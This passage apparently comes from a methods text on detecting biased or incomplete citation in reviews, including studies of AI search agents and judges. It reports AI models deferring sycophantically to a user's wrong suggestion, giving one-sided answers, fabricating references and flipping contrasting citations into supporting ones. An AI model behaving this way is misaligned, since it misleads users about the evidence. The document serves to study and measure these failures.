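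Gøtzsche looked up the protocol and found that the team's search terms had covered that phrase. Entering the term in PubMed in 2021 brought up both papers. The team also reported checking the reference lists of the studies they included, and three of those studies cited the 1987 paper.

Gøtzsche has an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can repeat the PubMed search. That search doesn't show why the papers were left out. The original search may have missed them, perhaps because it used a different database, or the reviewers may have found and rejected them. A list of studies that nearly qualified but were excluded, which the PRISMA guidelines call for, would show which happened. Two more studies would probably not have changed an average over 52 by much. In a smaller literature, such as the four diet trials that Leng studied, missing two would have been a serious error because it would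 have left out half the evidence.

### What a trial register reveals

Even a perfect search of publications will miss unpublished trials. Searching a trial register can find them if researchers have to register each trial before they know its result.

In the United States, companies seeking approval for a drug must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the unsuccessful ones. The FDA knows in advance what each trial will measure and judges the result itself. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) looked in journals for 105 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files.

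| | Positive | Negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 trials, as the FDA judged them | 53 | 52 |
| The 77 published trials, as the FDA judged them | 52 | 25 |
| The 77 published trials, as the articles reported them | 62 | 15 |

Researchers published all but one of the positive trials but fewer than half of the others. Ten negative trials were reported as positive, because their articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. Of the remaining 15 articles, only four stated plainly that the drug had done no better than placebo. Most of the others had abstracts that made the result sound better than it was.

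An editor who found all 77 articles would therefore conclude that 81% of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 50%. Better search terms wouldn't correct this, and a writer who cited all 77 as published wouldn't have cherry-picked. Later papers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, which adds to the bias.

Page and colleagues suggest that reviewers can sometimes restrict a meta-analysis to trials that were registered before their results were known. If some of those results never appear, reviewers can at least count how many are missing. But few trials may qualify, which makes the estimate less precise. In many fields this option doesn't exist. Greenberg, for example, had no register of biopsy studies of muscle disease to consult.

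### Estimating how much the searches missed

Without a register, an editor can estimate the number of missing studies from the overlap between two searches. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

Suppose one search finds 45 relevant studies and another finds 40, with 30 in common. The second search found 30 of the first search's 45 studies, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of everything else, then its 40 studies are two-thirds of the total:

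$$N \approx \frac{45 \times 40}{30} = 60$$

Together the two searches found 55 different studies, so about five are still missing.

The calculation assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a study because the first one did. This is seldom true, since some studies are easy for any search to find and others are hard. Suppose there are really 100 studies, of which 50 name the drug in the abstract and 50 mention it only in the full text. Each search finds 90% of the easy studies and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 50 in all. The searches will have about 41 studies in common, and the estimate will be

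$$N \approx \frac{50 \times 50}{41} \approx 61$$

Together the two searches found 59 studies, so the editor would think two were missing when 41 were. Both searches had the same weakness, even though neither copied the other. If abstracts leave out null results, most of the missing studies could be null. The estimate is best read as a minimum, since it can be too high only if the searches tend to find different studies, for example because they cover different databases.

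The editor can also use the text being checked to test their search. If the search finds 15 of the 20 relevant studies that the text cites, it has missed a quarter of them. It has probably missed at least as large a share of the uncited studies, since those tend to be harder to find. But the editor should leave the five missed studies out of the sampling frame, because adding them would bias the list towards the writer's choices.

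### Using an AI tool as the second search

AI search tools make a second search easy. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested one of them, Elicit, on the questions of four completed reviews. Elicit took the 500 papers it ranked most relevant from the Semantic Scholar index and screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match each review. The researchers asked the original reviewers whether any additional studies Elicit found should have been included.

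The last column of this table applies the capture-recapture formula to their counts.

| Review | Original search found | Elicit found | Both found | Either found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 16 | 14 | 58 | 64 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 54 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 54 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 16 | 12 | 45 | 55 |

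Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a search finds. Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5% across the four reviews (range 25.5% to 69.2%), compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder ran the tests in February and March 2025, and Elicit changes often, so the figure may not describe the current version.

Both averages are probably too high, because Lau and Golder could count only the studies that at least one search had found. For breast reconstruction, the original search found 41 of 45 known studies, or 91%. If the true total is 55, it found only 75%. That total is very rough because the two searches had only 12 studies in common, and it could plausibly be from 45 to about 65.

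Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It never retrieved 91 of them and rejected the other 34. Most of the 91 were available to it in Semantic Scholar, so the main problem was how it chose its 500 papers. Its screening was also erratic. It accepted nine studies published before 2015, although the criteria excluded them, and it scored two copies of the same article differently, accepting one and rejecting the other.

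Still, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Four were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase had indexed. About 42% of the studies it selected were eligible, whereas reviewers using the original searches had to screen far more irrelevant records. This makes Elicit useful as a second search, though it would be a poor choice as the only one.

For checking citations, low sensitivity may matter less than sensitivity that differs between positive and null studies. A search that finds 40% of the positive studies and 40% of the null ones gives a smaller list, but the citation rates calculated from it will be about right. A search that finds 95% of the positive studies and half of the null ones has a much higher sensitivity but could hide the omissions the editor is looking for. Lau and Golder didn't compare the results of the studies Elicit found with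 the results of those it missed, but they suggest this comparison for future research.

When an editor checks an AI-written review with another AI search, the two searches may not be independent. Both tools may draw on the same index, rank papers by the same abstracts and use similar language models. If the editor pastes in the review's conclusion and asks for relevant studies, the second search may also be biased in the same direction as the first, since a hypothesis in a request can steer an agent. The second tool may then give a null study the same low rank that kept the first tool from reading it. It helps to use a different index, search a trial register and have someone who hasn't read the review write the question.

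The editor can check for this dependence with a third list. Suppose a register leads to 50 published trials, and each AI search finds 30 of them. If the searches were independent, they would share about 18 trials (30 × 30 / 50). If they share 27, the second search has added only three trials to the first. Capture-recapture would then put the total at about 33, although the editor already knows of 50.

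## Controlled experiments with AI systems that search, write and check

Researchers who experiment on an AI system can fix the collection of documents in advance and log what the system retrieves, so they know whether it missed a study or found it and left it out. They can also plant a wrong idea, or delete a fact from a text, and measure the effect.

### Finding the right papers and describing them correctly

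In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Vinay Kumar Chaganti tested a research agent small enough to run on a laptop. Its language model, Qwen3-4B, has about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Chaganti built 63 tasks from recent papers on machine learning and language technology. In each task, the agent received a paper's title and abstract as its research question and wrote a short report with citations. A source counted as relevant if the paper cited it, and tasks had an average of 17.7 relevant sources.

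The agent worked with a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, made up of the 63 papers and everything they cited. Because every relevant source was in the collection, the agent could miss one only by failing to retrieve it or choosing not to cite it.

Chaganti varied how much of each document the model saw while writing, from the first 400 characters to the first 1,500, and whether the documents came from the agent's own search or straight from the list of relevant sources. In the table, fidelity is the share of cited claims that the cited source supported, and coverage is literature coverage.

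| Characters shown per document | Fidelity, own search | Coverage, own search | Fidelity, relevant sources supplied | Coverage, relevant sources supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

When the agent did its own searching, showing it more of each document raised fidelity from 0.45 to 0.58 but left coverage near 0.40. Supplying the relevant sources raised coverage to about 0.60 but did not improve fidelity. With 1,500 characters of each document shown, fidelity was the same whether the agent searched or was given the sources. With 400 characters, it was lower when the sources were supplied. About three in ten of the papers that the agent found and cited were not on the list of relevant sources, yet its claims were just as well supported.

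To find where the agent lost the missing sources, Chaganti split coverage into two factors. Let $G$ be the relevant sources, $R$ the sources the agent retrieved and $C$ the sources it cited. If the agent cites only what it has retrieved, then

$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|R \cap G|}$$

Literature coverage equals retrieval recall (the share of the relevant sources that the search found) times the share of those that the agent cited. Here the search found 43% of the relevant sources and the agent cited about 92% of those, so coverage was about 40% (0.43 × 0.92 ≈ 0.40). On a question with 18 relevant sources, the agent would find about eight and cite seven. Telling it to cite every relevant source it found would add only one more.

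The editor of the migraine review split the citation rates in the same way, but separately for positive and null studies. Chaganti didn't record the papers' findings, so the experiment measures coverage and can't show whether the agent favoured one kind of result.

Chaganti concludes that better retrieval is the only remaining way to raise coverage, but the table suggests that it would help less than the formula implies. If the agent had still cited 92% of the relevant sources when it received all of them, its coverage would have been 0.92, but it reached only about 0.60. It probably lacked the space to cite more, since its reports made only about 18 cited claims each. A writer who finds more sources will therefore tend to cite a smaller share of them.

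A side experiment with shorter reports tested three ways for software to repair citations after a report is written: deleting the claims that a checker judged unsupported, rewriting them, or attaching them to other sources. All three raised fidelity from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69 but lowered coverage from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.30. Deleting unsupported claims removed about three in ten of the relevant sources the reports had cited. An editor who tells a writer to cut every doubtful citation may get a more accurate review that represents less of the literature.

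The fidelity scores come from a small language model that judges whether one text supports another. A second automated judge agreed with it on 75% of 9,226 claims. The second judge's scores also rose when the agent was shown more text, but they were slightly higher for the reports with supplied sources (0.65 against 0.61), so the exact tie at 0.58 may be an artifact of the first judge. Nobody compared either judge with human readers. The experiment used only one model. The first 1,500 characters of a paper are mostly its title and abstract, so the agent may have improved because it could read the whole abstract. If so, showing it still more text might not help.

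A more serious limitation, which other benchmarks share, is that relevance is defined by reference lists that the papers' authors chose. Here the agent usually could not correct a one-sided selection, because the collection held only the 63 papers and the works they cited, and so lacked any study that all the authors had neglected.

### Starting a search from a wrong answer

Nobody steered Chaganti's agent towards a conclusion, but users often steer agents by mentioning the answer they expect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measures what happens when that answer is wrong.

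They generated 200 small fictional worlds, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In one, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time name the true author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later ones name Maren Corvane, and the rest are irrelevant. An agent could make eight moves. In each move, it could either run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open one document. In half of the trials, the user also said, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check.

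The table shows how often each agent retrieved and opened at least one document that supported the true answer. The last two columns give changes in accuracy, in percentage points. One compares trials with and without the wrong suggestion. The other gives the change when Xiao and Yu kept the suggestion but also told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Retrieved: no suggestion → wrong suggestion | Opened: no suggestion → wrong suggestion | Effect of the suggestion on accuracy | Effect of the added instruction |
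|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | −15.2 | Not tested |
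| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | +2.0 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | +2.0 | Not tested |

The same suggestion harmed different models at different stages. The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next still found it in most trials but opened it much less often. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku nearly always opened the contrary evidence they found, but the suggestion still made them wrong more often. MiniMax opened a document supporting the true answer in 135 trials and apparently gave the planted answer in 45% of them. The suggestion had no detectable effect on the other three Claude models.

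The queries explain much of the trouble with the GPT models. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. Because the search tool matched keywords, these queries mostly returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was searching for confirmation or only copying the name. Either way, the remedy is to leave the expected answer out of the query, as systematic reviewers do with words like "effective".

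Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence restored most of the lost accuracy for the GPT models. GLM-5 became much more accurate while opening hardly any additional contrary documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more contrary documents but became less accurate. A gentler instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, helped three models, made little difference to two and made MiniMax worse. Xiao and Yu tested these instructions on only six models and call the results exploratory, but the results are enough to show that opening contrary evidence doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion.

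An agent can also reach a wrong answer without any suggestion from the user. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and the other the wrong one. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable data. When the models received all the evidence without having to search, order had a detectable effect on only one of ten. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents could make only three moves in the search version, but it supports giving a checker the complete list of studies where one exists.

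Earlier work on a question can have a similar effect. Qwen3-Next changed direction in every trial when its log was empty, in 87% of trials after ten irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after ten searches that had followed a dead end. The effect was much smaller in the other models and absent in MiniMax.

These worlds are much simpler than a scientific literature. A typical document is under 20 words long, the evidence is evenly split and one answer is certainly right. The effect of a wrong suggestion may also come from deference to the user as much as from confirmation bias. Following the user isn't always a mistake, since suggesting the correct answer raised accuracy, by 30.5 points for Luna. But pasting a review's conclusion into a search tool carries a similar risk, and the size of that risk may depend heavily on the model behind the tool.

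### Noticing that something is missing

An editor could give an AI system the sources and the text and ask whether the text leaves anything out, instead of steering the search. The best test of this comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. The companies that sell them often use a second language model, called a judge, to compare each note with the transcript.

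In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, from one note in 293 pairs, and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often an LLM judge scored the note with the error below the one without it, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

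They tried eight versions of the judge, which scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four versions had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. The other four also had instructions to look for missing information, but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

In everyday use, a judge has no perfect version of the same note for comparison, which makes its task even harder. The best of the eight by the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones. Another version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the perfect ones. Asking about completeness mostly made the judges more likely to flag any note, whether or not it had omissions.

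Fox and colleagues say this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models saw an original document next to an edited copy. The models found nearly all the insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on deletions. Marking the place of each deletion recovered much of the loss, but a checker can't add these markers without already knowing what is missing.

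People may not have the same weakness. In a separate 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative because the task and texts were different. Physicians also know what such a message should contain, so they may notice a gap without a list, whereas an editor outside the field lacks that knowledge.

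### Listing first, then checking

Fox and colleagues got better results by checking the note for specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. One model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another pass removed weak items and graded the rest by clinical importance. The judge then checked whether the note contained each fact, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent.

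The researchers also tested a single prompt, produced by an automated prompt search, that told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. It worked only when the judge could reason at length.

| Method | Score on omissions | Score on added or altered content | Notes with omissions flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original judges | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
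| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods helped, but even the better one missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The separate list was also much worse than the original judge at spotting added or altered content, so looking for omissions didn't replace checking for support. This is unsurprising, because a system that goes through the transcript's facts one at a time doesn't check where the note's other statements came from.

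The list accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its score for detecting omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on each fact in a similar list gave 0.79. How the system combined those verdicts also mattered. Each list had about 38 facts, so omitting one barely changed the share of facts that a note covered, which averaged 95.3% for perfect notes and 92.9% for flawed ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a cut-off based on that share caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

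Literature coverage has the same weakness as a measure. A review of the migraine drug that omits one large, decisive trial has the same coverage as a review that omits one small pilot. Treating every omission as a fault doesn't work either, because good notes and fair reviews both leave things out. A cruder system that listed about 62 facts per consultation, important or not, flagged nearly 99% of the perfect notes.

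Fox and colleagues built their test notes from lists of facts, which may have given an unfair advantage to methods that make such lists. They reply that the cruder system, which used different prompts and a different model to make its lists, ranked the pairs about equally well. A physician also compared ten notes on which the two kinds of judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time. However, ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was one of the study's authors.

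An editor can check citations the same way, treating the relevant literature as the transcript and each study as a fact. The editor takes a list of studies from an independent search and looks for each one in the review.

The analogy fails at the first step, because Fox and colleagues had the whole transcript, whereas an editor has to find the literature. Chaganti's agent retrieved only 43% of the relevant sources, even though all of them were in a collection of about a thousand documents. An editor whose search did no better would never consider the other 57%, however carefully they checked the sources they found.

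The second step, however, is easier with citations. The judges struggled partly because a note can express a fact in many ways, but a study has a title and authors that the editor can look up in the reference list. Most of the difficulty therefore shifts to making the list of studies to look for. The decision rule also has to change, because a note should record every critical fact but a review may not have room for every sound study. The editor has to compare citation rates instead of requiring every study to be cited.

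Other ways of detecting omissions also need a list. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in a source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary mentions the fact and change little if it doesn't.

They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The chance that the method ranked a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it was between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and correcting for that reduced the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method also needs the source and the fact in advance, so it can only test omissions that someone already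 suspects.

An AI agent's log can serve as a partial list for checking its report, since it shows what the agent retrieved. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges can use such logs. They took logs and reports from research agents, planted one flaw in each and asked 14 models to score the original and the flawed version. One of the planted flaws was leaving out of the answer relevant evidence that the agent had collected.

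The best judges scored the original higher in 46% of the tests of reasoning, 55% of the tests of tool use and 48% of the tests of finished reports. Because a tie counted as a failure, random scoring would succeed less than 50% of the time. For the group of flaws that included both omitted and invented evidence, the best judge succeeded only 38% of the time. Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning from 37% to 56%.

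The label "evidence omission" has two meanings here. In the tests of logs, it means that the agent left out evidence it had. In the tests of finished reports, *Time to REFLECT* uses it for a claim that lacks enough support, which is closer to a problem of fidelity.

### Letting an opponent supply the other side

OpenAI had hoped that debate would help against cherry-picked references. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions.

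The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, the participant either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds or talked to a single copy that argued for one side. The researchers chose that side at random, so the single copy argued for the wrong answer about half of the time. Participants could question the models before giving a final answer.

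Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream views (71.1% versus 55.9%). Its advantage among sceptics was smaller and could be due to chance (69.0% versus 64.3%).

The average for lone advisers hides two very different results, which the counts in the study make it possible to separate:

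| Who advised the participant | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A debate was much better than a misleading adviser but worse than an honest one. If these figures held for other mixtures of honest and misleading advice, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as a debate. The case for debate is therefore strongest where a reader has little reason to trust the writer.

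The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of letting an opponent supply omitted evidence. Rahman and colleagues collected accurate sources and misinformation for each claim in advance and gave them to debaters and lone advisers alike, so no debater had to search for a study that the other side had left out. Participants saw only the models' accounts of the sources, so they couldn't check the quotations.

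An opponent can also bring in new evidence, point out a flaw in an argument or simply show that the claim is in dispute, and any of these could make people less likely to accept a false claim. Two language models that classified the arguments found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of sessions with a lone adviser. This fits the idea that evidence from the other side matters, but the percentages measure how often such evidence appeared, not how much it helped.

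A better test would start with reviews that omit important studies but describe the rest correctly. In one condition, the opponent could criticise the review using only the studies the review cites. In another, the opponent could also search for more. Any difference in the readers' accuracy would come from the added evidence. The opponent should have to find the omitted studies itself, because if its search misses the same studies as the writer's, it can't tell the judge about them.

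## Audits of citations produced by AI systems

Researchers who audit commercial AI products can't control what the products will find, so they mostly work from the finished answers and the pages cited in them. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored products on both the accuracy of their citations and the balance of their answers.

An August 2025 audit tested nine search tools and deep research agents on 303 questions, including 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contentious issues. A language model split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each one. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for.

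A language model classified each statement as agreeing with the view implied by the question, disagreeing with it or doing neither. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of statements by the share that addressed the question.

| Product | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements per answer |
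|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, research mode | 79.1% | 54.7% | 124 |
| You.com, research mode | 72.3% | 63.1% | 24 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% | 5 |
| Perplexity, research mode | 58.0% | 63.1% | 7 |
| Gemini, research mode | 50.3% | 80.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 31.4% | 69.7% | 14 |

The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, which is why the paper's summary puts the range for research agents at 40% to 80%. With either figure, the systems with more accurate citations didn't always give more balanced answers. Copilot's citations were more accurate than Perplexity's, but its answers were one-sided far more often.

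A long answer should pass this test for balance easily. GPT-5's research mode made about 124 relevant statements per answer, yet more than half of its debate answers included nothing on one of the two sides. Gemini made about three statements per answer, which leaves little room for a second side, so its 80.1% rate of one-sided answers may be partly due to their brevity.

The questions also invited one-sided answers. GPT-5 argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. Venkit and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, though a one-sided answer might satisfy a user who wanted the case for that side.

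Because the model judged one-sidedness from the answer's text, the scores don't measure whether the sources represent the research. The cherry-picked migraine review would pass because it mentions two null studies, while an answer that said only that streptokinase reduces deaths after a heart attack would fail, although the pooled trials show that it does. Venkit and colleagues didn't search for sources that the products had missed, so nobody knows how many of the answers, one-sided or not, misrepresented the evidence. The "for" and "against" labels are also uncertain, because the researchers don't report comparing them with human judgments. They report such a comparison only for whether sources supported statements, where the language model and human annotators agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.62).

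The companies have since replaced these products. The research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini ran on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tested them in mid-2026. DeepTRACE's 2025 percentages are therefore not a guide to what a user would get now.

### Later audits of search products

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI search tools with an ordinary search engine on 11,000 real search queries. The tools included Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and GPT-4o-mini with web search. Of the websites in the top 100 for either GPT-4o-mini's citations or Google's ordinary results, only 25% were on both lists. For AI Overviews, the figure was 68%. GPT-4o-mini cited many more encyclopedias and almost no social media.

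This comparison uses sources from outside the AI systems, but the first page of Google results isn't the relevant body of research, and overlap with it doesn't measure how fairly a system selects sources. Most of the queries were also simple requests for information, with no contested evidence to select from.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the summaries used the sources they cited, by splitting each summary into single facts and estimating how many of them each source supported. In the AI Overviews, sources with a negative tone supported 13.8 percentage points less of the summary than the average source cited alongside them. The gap for GPT-4o-mini was 3.7 points and could be due to chance. An editor who only compared lists of citations would miss this, because a summary can cite a critical source and still leave out the criticism.

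However, a negative tone does not necessarily indicate a negative result. An article about a successful cancer treatment may use more negative words than one about a failed vitamin trial. The method also scores each source by its best-matching passage, which favours long documents, so differences in length could explain part of the gap.

Both audits relied mainly on one answer per question from each system, which is risky because the sources can change from run to run. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each. With GPT-5.5, an average of 44.5% of the pages it considered for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in 14 or more. An editor can criticise a single answer that cites three positive studies and no null ones, but needs repeated runs to tell whether the system tends to favour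 positive studies.

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how website owners can get ChatGPT to cite their sites. They didn't check whether the citations were accurate or fair. If owners succeed, ChatGPT's citations will partly reflect who tried hardest to be cited.

### Accurate answers to loaded questions

The bottled-water answers followed the wording of the question, which can be dangerous in medicine. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can mislead a patient even if every sentence agrees with its source. Suppose a patient asks about the symptoms of a condition that most specialists doubt exists. A system that takes the question literally will list the symptoms, but a good doctor would mention the doubt, because the patient presumably wants to know what is wrong with them.

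Wong and colleagues tested whether AI Overviews and Perplexity mention that a diagnosis is disputed, using 13 disputed diagnoses. Both products mentioned the dispute every time when the query was only the diagnosis's name. When the query asked for the symptoms, AI Overviews mentioned it for 56% of queries and Perplexity for 69%. Both products could evidently find the dispute, but they often left it out when the question was worded as if the diagnosis were accepted.

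In some cases the cited pages described the controversy. A grader who read those pages in full would notice the omission, but one who only searched them for the listed symptoms would find them and mark the citation as correct.

The researchers also asked AI Overviews and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and why it was dangerous. The overlap between the pages cited in the two answers, measured as the number cited in both divided by the number cited in either, averaged 0.16 for AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer had cited ten pages, an overlap of 0.16 would mean they shared about three. Even when both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it.

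Answers about the complications of these procedures had a similar fault. Only 4% of AI Overviews and 5% of Perplexity's answers gave statistics on how often the complications occur, and only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits. Without this context, a patient could read an accurate list of complications and conclude that a routine biopsy is too risky.

The results for disputed diagnoses are the most convincing, because only the wording of the question changed and the doubt about the condition was relevant in every case. The overlap figures are harder to interpret, because questions about safety and danger call for partly different sources and Wong and colleagues had no list of the sources a fair answer would cite. The study is also from early 2025, but GPT-5.6 showed the same weakness in Xiao and Yu's more recent experiments, where a wrong suggestion from the user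 changed what the model searched for.

### Fabrication and fame

A language model without web search has to cite from memory, which makes it easier to see what it tends to cite. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three databases. The share Naser classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

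Those rates are probably too high. Naser counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database entry, and 58% of the "fabricated" ones narrowly missed the cut-off. In a sample of 75 such near-matches, 71 were genuine. Counting them as real lowers the range to 9.3%–23.8%.

The models also preferred highly cited papers. A typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100 citations. The real papers that GPT-5-mini cited had a median of 1,036, compared with 362 for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini fabricated least and Haiku 4.5 fabricated most, which suggests that a model that fabricates less may also cite a less representative selection of papers.

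With only ten models, the evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation between fabricating less and citing more famous papers is about 0.47, which could easily arise by chance. Without GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, the correlation among the remaining eight models is almost exactly zero.

Naser's prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which encouraged the models to cite famous work. This may explain much of the gap between the references the models chose and those in a typical paper, but it can't explain the differences between models, because all ten got the same prompts.

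A trade-off between accuracy and representativeness is still plausible, because famous papers are mentioned many times in training data and models can recall their details more reliably. A model can therefore avoid fabrication by citing only those papers. Filtering a model's references could also favor famous papers. Naser found that 95.6% of references given by at least three models were real, compared with 16.5% of those given by only one. Keeping only the references that several models gave would remove most fabrications, but probably also many real papers that are less well known.

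A model that prefers famous papers can favor positive results without a separate preference for them, because authors tend to cite positive studies more often. In the stroke research that Misemer and colleagues examined, the two positive trials received about 59% of the yearly citations to the eight alteplase trials. A model that cited the eight trials in proportion to their existing citations would also give about 59% of its citations to those two, though they make up only a quarter of the trials.

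### Replacing the citations in published papers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested more directly whether models avoid disagreement. From 1,746 papers at three 2025 conferences on language technology, they removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six models the paper's title, the section heading, the neighbouring sentences and the number of works cited, and asked each model to write a replacement sentence citing the same number of real papers.

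A separate language model classified the citations in the original human sentences and in the models' replacements. It counted a citation as supporting if the cited work backed up the paper's claims or methods, as contrasting if the work was a competing approach, a contrary finding or a baseline that the paper improved on, and as background otherwise. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the citations in the human sentences and between 10.7% and 17.2% in the models' sentences.

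One of the papers says that language models "fail to achieve functional ToM", meaning that they can't use an understanding of other people's beliefs to make decisions. GPT-5.1 replaced this with a sentence saying that language models can show such abilities, and cited a different paper for it. When the human sentence expressed contrast, the models wrote a supporting one like this in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. They turned support into contrast in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

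Three people labelled a small sample of the sentences, and by majority vote the contrasting share fell from 26% in the human versions to 18% in GPT-5.1's, so the shift isn't just an artifact of the classifier. More context and live web search made little difference, so better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In a subset chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, GPT-5.1's share was 10.9% without search and 10.2% with it.

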